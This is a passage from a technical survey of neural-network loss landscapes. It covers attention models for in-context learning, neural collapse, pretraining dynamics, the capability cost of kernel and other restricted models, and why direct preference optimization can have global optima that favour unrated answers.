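For long prompts, the step size in each direction approaches 1/λᵢ, where λᵢ is the variance in that direction, which solves the regression exactly. The step sizes are smaller for short prompts. With variances 4 and 1 and ten examples, they are 0.20 and 0.63 instead of 0.25 and 1.

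The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs with the same covariance in every prompt. It identifies a global minimum but does not rule out local minima that are not global. Ruiqi Zhang, Spencer Frei and Peter Bartlett proved the third claim, that training reaches a global minimum, for gradient flow on the population loss from a suitable starting point. Barnfield, Sen and Sur (2026) point out in *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* that this proof also requires the input distribution to stay the same across prompts.

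The one-dimensional model shows why this assumption matters. Suppose the prompts are very long, and the inputs have variance 1 in half of them and variance 3 in the other half. The right value of pq is 1 for the first kind and ⅓ for the second. The loss is still quadratic in pq, so the landscape remains benign, but pq is about 0.36 at the minima. The model's predictions are then 64% too small on the first kind of prompt and 7% too large on the second. Training can therefore easily find a global minimum at which the model hasn't learned regression.

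Barnfield and colleagues prove a general version of this failure for data in which the covariance, the task and the noise vary together. No choice of weights makes a single attention layer converge to the best prediction as the prompt grows, with or without softmax and with any finite number of heads. They solve the problem by stacking linear attention layers and feeding the original inputs into each one, so that the network can compute the inverse covariance from the prompt. In the simplest version, training adjusts a single number α, and each layer multiplies the error by 1 − αv, where v is the variance along the informative direction. Gradient flow converges, and as the depth grows, the trained α approaches the value that minimizes the worst-case error. For variances between 1 and 3 this value is 0.5, so each layer at least halves the error, and ten layers reduce it to 0.1% or less of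 its initial size. The optimality theorem requires infinitely long prompts and infinite depth, with all but one or two weights frozen.

### Softmax on Gaussian prompts

Softmax attention is harder to analyze, but it becomes linear in one important case. Suppose the prompt consists of infinitely many independent draws from a Gaussian with mean m and covariance Γ. Weighting each draw z′ by exp(z′ᵀUz), where z is the query, gives a Gaussian with covariance Γ and mean m + ΓUz. The layer's output is therefore V(m + ΓUz), a linear function of the query plus a constant.

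*Attention-based PCA* (2026) classifies the critical points for rank-one attention on such prompts. These points match the critical points of the best rank-one matrix approximation problem. The only minima are the scaled leading eigenvector of the covariance and its negative, and both are global.

### Gaussian mixtures

The softmax matters again when the tokens form several clusters. In *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures*, Gabet, Boursier and Boyer (2026) show that if the clusters share a covariance, the layer adds a linear map of the query to a weighted average of the cluster centers, with weights that depend on the query.

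Their landscape theorem, from October 2026, is about classification. The prompt contains infinitely many labeled points from two classes, with means m₁ and m₋₁ and a common covariance Γ, and the layer has to score a new point x. Its output has the form

f(x) = w·x + b + r·σ(s₀ + s·x),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) and the class proportions determine s₀. The loss is the logistic loss over the whole population, and the best possible score is a linear function, w*·x + b*.

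Gabet and colleagues call w, b, r and s the effective coordinates. In these coordinates every critical point is a global minimum. For any fixed s, the score is linear in w, b and r, so the loss is convex in them. Setting r = 0, w = w* and b = b* gives the best possible score whatever the value of s. At a critical point the derivatives with respect to w, b and r are all zero, so by convexity the loss is the lowest possible. The function is also the same at all these points. Either r is zero, or s is zero and b absorbs the constant that remains.

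Training, however, adjusts the entries of U and V, and the effective coordinates are functions of these entries. For example, w = U₁Γv, where U₁ is a block of U and v is part of the last row of V. Returning to U and V can create new critical points, just as writing p as uv added a saddle to a simple bowl. As long as m₁ ≠ −m₋₁, these points can appear only where v = 0, and any that are not optimal have a direction of negative curvature. Every critical point is therefore a global minimum or a strict saddle, so the landscape is benign in the full sense.

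If m₁ = −m₋₁, then b always equals −r/2, so training cannot change b and r independently and the proof fails. Whether false minima exist in this case remains open. The case arises in practice because subtracting the overall mean from data with two equally common classes, a routine preprocessing step, produces this symmetry. For equally common classes, Gabet and colleagues prove that gradient flow reaches the optimum from certain starting points, but choosing one exactly requires knowing the class means and the covariance.

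#### Why this does not prove convergence

The theorem classifies finite points, but a training run may never settle at one. Take equally common classes, so that s₀ = 0, and any vector c. When R is large,

R·σ(c·x/R) ≈ R/2 + c·x/4.

Setting r = R, s = c/R, w = w* − c/4 and b = b* − R/2 therefore gives almost the best score, and the score gets closer to the best as R grows. At R = 10 and c·x = 2, it is within 0.002 of the best. The loss thus approaches its minimum as the parameters go to infinity.

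A run that escaped along this path would be harmless, since its function approaches the right one. But the theorem also does not rule out a run that escapes while its loss stays higher, as in the earlier trick of multiplying a loss by 1 + e⁻ᵇ. Gabet and colleagues argue that a proof of convergence therefore needs a separate argument that the parameters stay bounded, though they do not claim that gradient flow ever escapes. When the means are not opposite, they have such an argument only for runs that start close enough to a global minimum with r = 0 and s ≠ 0.

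Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, also obtain local guarantees, for a linear attention layer that learns to perform one update of a reinforcement-learning algorithm from a record of states, actions and rewards in its prompt. Gradient flow converges exponentially fast if it starts near the set of optimal weights.

#### Tasks that need selection

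The classification theorem covers a task that doesn't need softmax, because the best score is linear. Gabet and colleagues also study denoising, which means recovering a point from a noisy copy. Here the layer has to estimate which cluster the point came from. For two clusters whose centers are equally far from the origin, two softmax heads can compute the best answer exactly, but no stack of linear attention layers can get arbitrarily close to it. Gradient descent came close to the optimum in their experiment, but they prove nothing about the loss landscape for denoising.

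There is some evidence that false minima appear when the layer must select a relevant token. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (2025) considers a task in which the label depends on a single token at an unknown position. One direction in the token vectors marks the relevant token, and another carries its value. Minimizing the population loss numerically revealed a second minimum with higher error, in which the layer confuses the two directions.

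### Markov chains

*Optimality and NP-Hardness of Transformers in Learning Markovian Dynamical Functions* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses data somewhat closer to text, namely random sequences of 0s and 1s in which each state depends only on the one before it. Each prompt has its own transition probabilities and contains n example sequences of d + 1 states, plus a query sequence with its last state missing. One layer of linear attention has to predict that state.

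The loss is strictly convex in certain sums of products of the weights, so in these variables it has exactly one minimum, X*, and Ding and colleagues give a formula for it. For sequences of two states there are three variables,

X₁ = b₁a₁, X₂ = b₁a₂ + b₂a₁, X₃ = b₂a₂,

where b₁ and b₂ come from V and a₁ and a₂ from U. These are the coefficients of (b₁ + b₂t)(a₁ + a₂t), so recovering the weights amounts to factoring a quadratic.

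With ten examples and a first state that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the formula gives X* ≈ (0.07, 0.91, 0.42). The model's prediction is then

x·(0.07·A + 0.91·B + 0.42·C),

where x is the first state of the query, A is the share of examples that start with 1, B is the share that consist of two 1s, and C is the share that end with 1. If x is 0, the prediction is always 0, although the next state is 1 half the time on average. The layer multiplies everything by the query and has no constant term to fall back on. So the optimum is known in closed form, and it gives a useless answer on half the queries.

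For longer sequences, the convex problem has d(d + 1)(d + 2)/2 variables, but the layer has only (d + 1)² relevant weights (105 and 36 when d = 5). There may then be no weights that produce X*, and if so, the convex optimum is only a lower bound on the layer's loss. In Pilanci and Ergen's reformulation of ReLU networks, by contrast, every solution translates directly into a network.

Ding and colleagues prove that this translation, finding weights that match a given X, is NP-hard as d grows. They do not prove that training is hard, since gradient descent works on the weights directly and never has to solve for them from X. Their reduction encodes a known hard problem, separating two sets of points with a pair of planes, in equations of this type. It is less clear that the equations are hard for the single X* that a given sequence length and prompt size produce.

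In practice, the remedy is again to add layers. In experiments with sequences of six states, one layer did little better than guessing. When each state had three possible values, accuracy rose from 55% with one layer to 98% with three layers.

### Deeper networks

No theorem describes every critical point of a deep transformer in its ordinary parameters. Ahn and colleagues study stacks of linear attention layers with weights restricted to certain patterns. They show that at some critical points, each layer performs one step of an algorithm like preconditioned gradient descent. They do not prove that these points are global minima, although the loss there was close to zero in an experiment with three layers.

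Goel, Soltanolkotabi and Bartlett (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention*, prove convergence for any number of softmax layers, all trained at once on a finite sample. They use the fact that softmax is nearly linear on a long Gaussian prompt, so the whole network is close to a product of matrices. A change of variables turns the product into a sum, and in the limit of infinite data the loss becomes, up to a constant,

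½‖U₁V₁ᵀ + … + U_LV_Lᵀ − X*‖²,

where X* is now the matrix the network has to learn. After t steps on n samples, the excess error is at most

C₁e^(−ct) + C₂/n,

up to logarithmic factors, and the bound does not get worse with more layers.

This theorem establishes the second and third claims together, which is rare for attention. However, it applies only when the target is a linear function, which ordinary least squares would find directly, and when X* is symmetric with positive eigenvalues. It also requires a special optimizer and penalty. The optimizer may still be useful in practice. When Goel and colleagues trained three-layer models to forecast a chaotic system, the models had a mean squared error of 0.27 using the optimizer without the penalty, compared with 2.2 using AdamW. A less restricted version, which has no convergence theorem, reached 0.04.

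### Neural collapse

Networks that classify images often develop a regular structure called neural collapse. In the last hidden layer, all training examples of a class have nearly the same feature vector, the class averages point as far away from each other as possible, and the output weights line up with these averages. The usual explanation treats the last-layer features as free variables, as if the earlier layers could produce any features. This simplified problem has a benign landscape, but its relevance to real networks was in doubt.

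*Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) justifies the simplification of treating features as free variables for very deep residual networks with weight decay. Each layer of a residual network adds a correction to its input. L such layers can multiply a number by roughly eᵃ if each multiplies it by 1 + a/L. Every layer then has a weight of a/L, and the sum of squared weights is a²/L, which shrinks to zero as the network gets deeper. In the limit, the network can move the features anywhere without increasing the weight-decay penalty. For both squared error and cross-entropy, every global minimum approaches neural collapse as depth grows, with the distance shrinking roughly as 1/√L.

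The argument works for blocks with one weight matrix between additions. Standard transformer blocks have two in their feedforward part, so a correction of a/L requires two weights of size √(a/L), and the sum of squared weights no longer shrinks as the depth grows. The result of Súkeník and colleagues therefore requires weight decay on these layers to weaken with depth. With constant weight decay, collapse is not optimal on some data sets.

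This theorem covers networks with layer normalization and, for transformers, real softmax attention, so it keeps more of the architecture than any other theorem here. But it describes only global minima, and a benign landscape in the free features does not imply one in the weights. It also determines the features of only the training examples, so the network's behavior on other inputs remains open. In experiments with networks of up to 34 blocks, trained for 5,000 passes over the data, collapse became more pronounced with depth.

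### The distance to a production language model

The theorem about neural collapse assumes that a context determines its label. That is reasonable for spam detection, but Súkeník and colleagues point out that it fails for language pretraining, where many different words can follow the same text. Most of the other theorems assume Gaussian tokens that are independent of each other given the task. In text, nearly all the information lies in the order of the tokens and how they depend on each other. The proofs also rely heavily on the Gaussian assumption, because it makes softmax linear.

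Pretraining typically uses most of its text only once, which suits theorems about the population loss, but a run then stops when the data or the budget is used up, whether or not it has converged. Wen (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, conjectures that the pretraining loss resembles a deep valley with a river at the bottom. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025) offers a model with two variables:

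ℓ(x, y) = c(y) + ½a(y)x².

Here x is the position across the valley, where the walls are steep, and y is the position along the river, where the loss falls slowly. Gradient noise of variance σ² keeps x bouncing between the walls, which adds about ησ²/4 to the loss at step size η. A large step size moves y downstream quickly, and cutting the step size tenfold at the end removes 90% of the added loss. This would explain why the loss of language models often drops sharply when developers reduce the step size.

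The river valley is still a hypothesis, and *Through the River* (2025) describes it as one. If it is right, a pretraining run ends partway down the river, where c(y) is still falling. The third claim then fails even if the landscape has no false minima, because the run stops before it reaches a minimum. This would fit the finding that gradient norms often do not fall to zero in practice.

Production models also go through several kinds of training. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) treats pretraining and alignment as separate stages, each with its own body of theory. Each later stage starts where the last one stopped and minimizes a different loss, so the finished model may not be near a minimum of the pretraining loss and can lose properties that held there. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites a case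 in which one pass over an ordinary instruction data set raised Llama-2-7B's rate of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8%.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much a finished model's weights can change before its performance drops. They added random noise to the weights of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and recorded benchmark scores for general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. The scores stayed almost constant up to a certain amount of noise and then collapsed, so the landscape looks like a basin with a flat floor. For Qwen2.5-7B, they found with 99% confidence that noise of standard deviation 0.01 leaves the safety score unchanged in more than 90% of directions.

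The basin appears in benchmark scores, which count each answer as right or wrong. When Chen and colleagues used likelihoods, which are closer to the training loss, the surface was smooth. A flat floor in these scores therefore doesn't show that training reached a minimum. Testing random directions also gives little information about the directions an optimizer would choose. When Chen and colleagues searched for the worst direction, even the smallest step they tested destroyed all the measured abilities. Ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples broke the safety training of Qwen2.5-7B but hardly changed its other scores.

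## What benign objectives cost in capability

Most landscape theorems apply to models far more restricted than a production transformer. If a developer accepts such a restriction to get a guarantee, the model may be unable to represent the function it needs, may need far more data because it cannot learn its own features, or may have to be impractically large. The severity of these problems differs greatly between restrictions, and for several restrictions nobody seems to have measured it.

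### Functions out of reach

Linear networks lose the most capability, because they can compute only linear maps, however many layers they have. If the input is standard Gaussian and the target is a single ReLU, the best linear function with an offset leaves 27% of the variance unexplained. If the target is the product of two independent Gaussian inputs, the best linear function is a constant, which explains none of the variance.

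Tree tensor networks can represent products and logical formulas, but compactly only if the tree suits the problem. Furman and colleagues use a rank condition to characterize what a tree can represent. Cutting a branch divides the inputs into two groups. The target's values then form a table with a row for every setting of one group and a column for every setting of the other. The branch needs at least as many dimensions as the table's rank.

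Suppose a model must test whether two 32-bit strings are equal. If some branch of a tree separates one string from the other, the table of answers, with a row for each value of the first string and a column for each value of the second, is an identity matrix with 2³² rows, so the branch needs more than four billion dimensions. A tree that pairs each bit with its counterpart needs only two dimensions per branch, but the designer has to know the pairing in advance. A fully connected ReLU network can compute the test with 65 units, whatever order the bits come in.

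Kernel methods have a different limitation. A kernel k(x, x′) is a fixed measure of how similar two inputs are, and kernel regression predicts

f(x) = Σ aᵢ k(x, xᵢ),

with one term per training example. Fitting the numbers aᵢ by least squares is a convex problem, and with enough examples many common kernels can approximate any continuous function. But every prediction uses all the training examples, so a kernel predictor takes about as much work to evaluate as to learn, as Furman and colleagues point out. It therefore can't be a compact solution to a problem that takes an enormous number of examples to learn.

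The linear-skip theorem of Zimmermann and colleagues also restricts the function, because it covers only minima without negative output weights. The skip itself adds only one weight per input and does not limit what the network can compute. But at the minima the theorem covers, the network is a positive combination of ReLUs plus a linear map, which is always a convex function of the input. Its value halfway between two inputs never exceeds the average of its values at those inputs. The benefit of a drug that works best at a moderate dose is not a convex function of the dose, so the theorem cannot cover a network that has learned it.

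Convexity in the input is also not enough to make the landscape benign. *Beyond Overparameterization* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that are convex in their input because every unit applies an even power and all weights after the first layer are nonnegative. Even for the simple target ½x₁⁴ + ½x₃⁴, the paper constructs one training problem with a false minimum and another with a saddle where the loss first falls at fourth order. Engineers use input-convex networks in predictive control and power systems, where convexity makes it easier to search for the best input but doesn't help with the search over weights.

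### Why fixed features need more data

An infinitely wide network in the neural tangent kernel regime is a kernel predictor whose kernel stays fixed during training. The kernel compares how the outputs at two inputs respond to small changes in the weights. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that, as a result, nothing that happens inside the network during training affects how its predictions evolve.

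To see what this costs, let the input have d coordinates and let the target depend on a single unknown direction w:

y = z⁴ − 6z² + 3, where z = w·x.

*Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (2019) proves a limit for kernels with no preferred direction, on d-dimensional inputs spread evenly over a sphere. With between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1) examples (leaving a small margin at both ends), such a kernel can fit at most a polynomial of degree ℓ. This target has almost no component below degree four, so the kernel needs about d⁴ examples. The kernel treats all directions alike and must estimate every degree-four pattern separately. There are about 42 billion of these patterns when d = 1,000.

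A network can instead find w first and then fit a curve in one variable. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a two-layer network can learn polynomials of a few hidden directions from about d examples, up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of d. For the target above with d = 1,000, the network needs on the order of 10³ examples, compared with 10¹² for the kernel, ignoring constants and those factors.

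The proof follows the training step by step. The hidden weights start very small, and each gradient step then multiplies a unit's weight vector by approximately the same matrix,

(1/n) Σ ℓᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ,

where ℓᵢ is the derivative of the loss on example i when the network outputs zero. The matrix has large eigenvalues along the hidden directions, while the eigenvalues due to sampling noise are only about √(d/n) in size. Repeated multiplication therefore turns every unit toward the hidden directions. Too many steps would turn all the units toward the strongest one, so training of this layer stops after roughly √(log d) steps. A second stage then trains the output weights on fresh data, and this stage is convex.

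The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs, noiseless labels and a loss that carries a signal about every hidden direction. Squared error, the loss in most landscape theorems, gives no such signal for z⁴ − 6z² + 3, because the matrix above averages to zero. For such targets, Zhang and colleagues use the Huber loss, which grows only linearly for large errors.

Their result also shows that a developer can give up fixed features and still have a theorem. But the theorem applies to one training procedure with a prescribed stopping time, not to every minimum that other procedures might reach.

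One might hope to close the gap by choosing a better kernel. Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, shows that for some problems no choice is good enough. The input consists of m blocks of m² bits. Each block has a hidden condition that certain bits take certain values, and the label is positive if at least one block meets its condition. A two-layer ReLU network learns this to error ε, whatever the input distribution, in time at most

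exp(C·m^(2/3)·log²(m/ε)) for some constant C.

A linear classifier can represent all these targets only if its fixed list of features has at least 2^(cm) entries, for some constant c > 0. As m grows, this number outgrows every power of the network's training time, which itself grows faster than any power of m. Training the network again takes two stages. One gradient step turns some hidden units into counters of unmet conditions, and solving a convex problem then combines them.

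Depth can widen the gap further. Tang and colleagues study polynomial networks with L layers and units that compute k-th powers. Learning these networks with the neural tangent kernel takes about d^(k^(L−1)) examples, or d¹⁶ when k = 4 and L = 3. Their own method needs far fewer as L grows, with an exponent of order L², but it chooses which inputs to query and does not use gradient descent.

The size of the gap depends mostly on the target. *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (Ganguli and Constantinescu, 2026) compares methods on a circle, where the kernel's difficulty grows with the square of the target's frequency. A sawtooth built by composing L simple layers has 2^(L−1) peaks, so the kernel needs on the order of 4^L examples, about a million for L = 10, whereas the best possible method needs a number polynomial in L. Gradient descent fails to learn such sawtooths even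 for moderate L, so ordinary training would not achieve this advantage. On sparse parities, which depend on a few of the input bits, an ordinary two-layer network did achieve a test error four to six orders of magnitude lower than the kernel's. On smooth targets, the kernel was as good or better.

Learned features also have limits. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a suitably trained network needs about d² examples to learn the target z²·exp(−z²). This matches the known lower bound for methods that rely on noisy averages.

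A model can have a benign landscape and still learn features. The hidden layers of a deep linear network change during training, and *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) gives conditions under which a single step of feature learning lowers the test error. But linear networks are less expressive, because they can represent only linear functions.

### Measured gaps

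The largest direct comparison is in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (Adlam, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which compares the accuracy of kernels computed from several infinitely wide architectures with that of trained networks. On CIFAR-10, both the kernels and the networks trained on altered copies of the images, with 20 copies of each image for the kernels.

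| Test and architecture | Fixed kernel | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 64.1% | 69.4% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional without pooling | 81.3% | 85.6% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional with pooling | 91.2% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10, after training on synthetic images | 89.1% | 89.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, no altered copies | 44.7% | 43.1% and 45.4% |

The 4.8-point gap in the third row means that the kernel made more than twice as many errors. These scores are old, and CIFAR-10 stopped being a hard test long ago, but no later comparison of fixed kernels at this scale seems to have replaced them. The last two rows show practically no gap. The kernel for the synthetic images used 1.6 million images, and Tiny ImageNet has 100,000 training images in 200 classes.

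Part of the gap comes from how people train networks. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, 2020) found that large step sizes and weight decay break the correspondence between networks and kernels. In one convolutional architecture, a network trained with small steps and no weight decay scored 84.4%, close to the kernel's 84.8%. With large steps and weight decay, it scored 86.7%. Practitioners therefore have good reason for avoiding the conditions under which kernel theory describes a network well.

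A neural tangent kernel may describe its network poorly. When Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) added a layer to a network and updated its kernel to match, the prediction errors of the network and the kernel did not change in the same way (*Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*). A guarantee proved for the kernel would therefore not automatically hold for the network.

Kernel machines that learn their features have nearly caught up with neural networks on CIFAR-10. Milsom, Anson and Aitchison (2024), in *Stochastic Kernel Regularisation Improves Generalisation in Deep Kernel Machines*, reached 94.5% accuracy, about the level of similar neural networks. Recursive feature machines, another example, replace the kernel k(x, x′) with k(Wx, Wx′) and alternate between fitting the predictor and updating the matrix W (*The Features at Convergence Theorem*, 2025). Each fit is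 convex while W stays fixed, but that doesn't determine where the alternation ends up. These machines therefore recover the lost accuracy by giving up convexity in training as a whole, which is what made kernels attractive for a guarantee.

The evidence for language models is only indirect. *Don't be lazy* (2025) tests the effect of multiplying the correction that each of a transformer's L layers adds to its input by L^(−α). At α = 1, every layer keeps learning features fully. At α = ½, training is partly "lazy", meaning the network responds almost linearly to changes in some of its weights, as a kernel method would. The baseline is a standard method that does not adjust for depth.

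| Model | Loss at α = ½ | Loss at α = 1 | Extra compute at α = ½ | Compute saved at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 layers, width 1,984 | 2.326 | 2.286 | 20% | 12% |
| 179 layers, width 832 | 2.417 | 2.330 | 24% | 34% |

*Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026) reports the same pattern for another family of optimizers. Of the α values 0, ½ and 1, only α = 1 systematically lowers the loss as models get deeper. No landscape theorem covers the partly lazy models, so these figures don't measure the capability lost by requiring a guarantee, but they suggest that freezing features completely would make language modeling performance substantially worse.

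### Width and computation

The simplest argument that wide networks have no bad local minima applies only if a layer has at least one hidden unit per training example. A language model predicts every token in its training text, so each token counts as an example, and a corpus of ten trillion tokens would require a layer of about ten trillion units.

The models in the last table represent each token with 832 and 1,984 numbers, and Llama-3.1-8B uses 4,096. Feedforward layers are usually a few times wider than that, so the required 10¹³ units are still roughly a billion times more than a layer has in practice. If each unit had 4,096 inputs, the layer would have 4 × 10¹⁶ weights and take up 80 petabytes at 16 bits per weight. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* puts the strongest networks at trillions of parameters, so the layer would be thousands of times larger than any of those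 entire networks.

The same argument also has to change before it can apply to text. It requires the hidden outputs for all examples to be linearly independent, but two examples with identical contexts have identical hidden outputs at any width. One can merge such examples and aim for the lowest attainable loss instead of zero, but the width then has to match the number of distinct contexts, which is still enormous in a large corpus.

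Some theorems require smaller networks. Boursier and colleagues cite a width of about n/d, which with d = 4,096 inputs would be 2.4 billion units and about 10¹³ weights, within reach of the largest current models. But that result is for two-layer networks without weight decay, and it does not establish whether training ends in one of the parameter regions without false minima.

The kernel description requires even more width, since it becomes exact only as the ratio of examples to width goes to zero. According to *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026), when the number of examples is comparable to the width, a fully connected network still behaves much like its kernel with a changed scale, but a convolutional network can differ substantially. For a language model, the ratio is around a billion, very far from that limit.

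Kernel regression avoids the wide layer but requires comparing every pair of training examples. Adlam and colleagues needed about 100 terabytes to store the comparisons for five million images, and 10¹³ examples would need 4 × 10¹⁴ terabytes. They also tried four approximations on 1.6 million images, and all were less accurate than solving the full problem.

Comparing every pair of training images, which a neural network doesn't have to do, also takes a lot of computation. The best type of kernel took around 300 GPU-hours for CIFAR-10. Full ImageNet has 20 times as many images, and so 400 times as many pairs, and at the usual resolution each pair takes 2,401 times as much work. That comes to nearly 300 million GPU-hours on the hardware of the time.

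### Where a restriction costs little

For a linear system with quadratic costs, the best policy of any kind is linear in the state, so a neural network could not outperform a linear controller. A nonlinear controller may do better where the linear model is inaccurate, but in that case the theorem no longer applies to the real machine, whichever controller is used.

Restricting training to a convex head can also sacrifice little capability, as COALA's results against DPO suggest, provided the frozen features already contain what the task needs. With weak features, the head can perform poorly. *Cumulative-Goodness Free-Riding in Forward-Forward Networks* (2026) cites results for a linear classifier on frozen features from a three-layer convolutional network trained one layer at a time. The classifier correctly labeled 80.8% of CIFAR-10 images but only 35.7% of Tiny ImageNet images.

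A developer can estimate in advance whether fixed features will do. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) describes a measure called centered kernel alignment. Let K be the table of kernel similarities between training examples and y the list of labels. After subtracting averages, the measure is

⟨K, yyᵀ⟩ / (‖K‖·‖yyᵀ‖),

where the numerator multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the results. It equals 1 if the kernel rates two examples as similar exactly when they share a label. If each of 10,000 examples is similar only to itself and the two labels are equally common, it is about 0.01, and the kernel can memorize the labels but not generalize from them. High alignment means that a model can generalize well with hardly any feature learning.

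The same paper studies reinforcement learning in which a program checks the model's answers. It hypothesizes that this training is lazy, meaning that it barely changes the features. If so, restricting training to fixed features might reduce capability only slightly at that stage, at least on tasks for which pretraining has produced well-aligned features. Training would still not be convex, however, because expected reward is generally not a convex function of the model's outputs.

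Fixed features can help when the training data change over time. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) trained image classifiers on a sequence of tasks and varied how strongly their features changed. The features hardly moved below a threshold, but above it they changed quickly and the networks forgot more of what they had learned earlier. Some loss of learning ability may be worth accepting if a developer wants later training to preserve a property.

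Skip connections are the clearest case of a change that can help both theory and performance. *Branch Scaling Manifests as Implicit Architectural Regularization for Improving Generalization* (2024) shows that the kernel of a very deep residual network tends to ¼ for every pair of distinct inputs unless the corrections added by the residual branches shrink fast enough with depth. The kernel then no longer reflects how similar two inputs are. In the paper's experiments, faster shrinkage improved both kernel regression and trained convolutional networks. These results concern residual branches, and nobody appears to have tested on real data how the learned linear skip of Zimmermann and colleagues affects accuracy.

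### The costs side by side

| Restriction | What is proved | Largest demonstration | Measured loss of performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear network | every local minimum is global for squared error | few direct uses | none needed: it cannot fit nonlinear targets |
| Fixed kernel | fitting is convex | 5 million images | 4.8 points on CIFAR-10, about zero on Tiny ImageNet without altered copies |
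| Tree tensor network | minimum-norm local minima are global if the tree can represent the target | parity of 8 bits | no comparison |
| One hidden unit per example | no false minimum where hidden outputs are linearly independent | nothing near language-model scale | no comparison at that scale |
| Linear skip, no negative output weights | such minima are global for planar teachers and Gaussian inputs | synthetic teachers | no comparison |
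| Convex head on a frozen model | each training phase is convex | language model with 8 billion parameters | none against DPO in the main test |
| Linear controller with full state | gradient domination | linear systems | none while the linear model is accurate |

The table has no row for frontier-level agents because nobody seems to have trained a fixed kernel or a tree tensor network to carry out long software or research tasks, and COALA's tests covered short answers from models of at most 8 billion parameters. The image results are a poor basis for extrapolating to agents, since the gap there ranged from nothing to a doubling of the error rate, depending on the data and how the networks were trained.

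## Why a known minimum can still behave badly

Suppose a developer accepts one of these restrictions, a theorem describes every minimum, and training reaches a minimum. Whether the model behaves well then depends on the fourth and fifth claims, that every such minimum has the wanted property and that the property holds in deployment. The fourth claim fails for one of the most widely used losses in preference training. Researchers have worked out the optima of that loss, so they know exactly how the claim fails.

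### A preference loss with too many optima

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the baseline in the COALA experiments, starts from an objective with a sensible optimum. Let π(y) be the probability that a model gives answer y to some prompt, π₀(y) the same probability under the reference model where training starts, and r(y) the reward for y. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) maximizes the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from the reference. The best policy is

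π(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where the constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. DPO also assumes the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which people prefer answer w to answer l with probability σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). In that difference Z cancels, so training can minimize

−log σ(β log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β log[π(l)/π₀(l)])

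without a separate reward model. Llama 3 and OLMo both used DPO.

Unfortunately, Z was the only term that involved any answers outside the pair. Take three possible answers, A, B and C, with a reference probability of one third each, and let β = 1. Annotators compare only A and B, and they prefer A 99% of the time. The average loss is lowest when σ(log[π(A)/π(B)]) = 0.99, so every policy that makes A 99 times as likely as B is a global minimum. Here are two of them:

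| Policy | A (preferred) | B (rejected) | C (unrated) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.891 | 0.009 | 0.1 | 0.056 |
| Second | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.056 |

The first policy usually gives the preferred answer. The second nearly always gives an answer that nobody has rated, which could be anything. The loss is a convex function of log[π(A)/π(B)] with a single minimum, so the landscape is benign. But this guarantee has the same defect as the weaker theorems about matrix problems, where all minima have equal loss but may correspond to different functions.

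Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, proved that such optima exist for whole data sets. They assume each answer appears in only one pair, with one label, and the model has a separate parameter for every answer. The loss then never reaches a minimum, but keeps falling as the rejected answers become less likely. In the limit, a policy is optimal exactly when it gives the rejected answers zero probability and each preferred answer some positive probability, however small. Nearly all the probability can go to answers outside the data. Raising β changes how fast training approaches such a policy, but not which policies are optimal. The assumptions are crude, but preference data usually contain only one or a few labels per pair, and the models have far more parameters than there are pairs.

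More labels would not solve this problem. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, show that it remains when the loss is averaged over the whole data distribution. If a policy minimizes the loss, so does any policy made from it by multiplying the probabilities of all the sampled answers by a common factor and distributing the remaining probability over the other answers in any way. In the table, dividing the probabilities of A and B by nine and giving the freed 0.8 to C turns the first policy into the second.

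### What happens in training

Fisch and colleagues show that DPO training does reach bad optima in a simple model that ignores word order and gives each word one score. Suppose the preferred sentence is "the film was good" and the rejected one is "the film was bad". The sentences differ only in "good" and "bad", so DPO raises the score of "good" and lowers the score of "bad". As training continues, the most likely four-word output becomes "good good good good", and the probability of the preferred sentence tends to zero.

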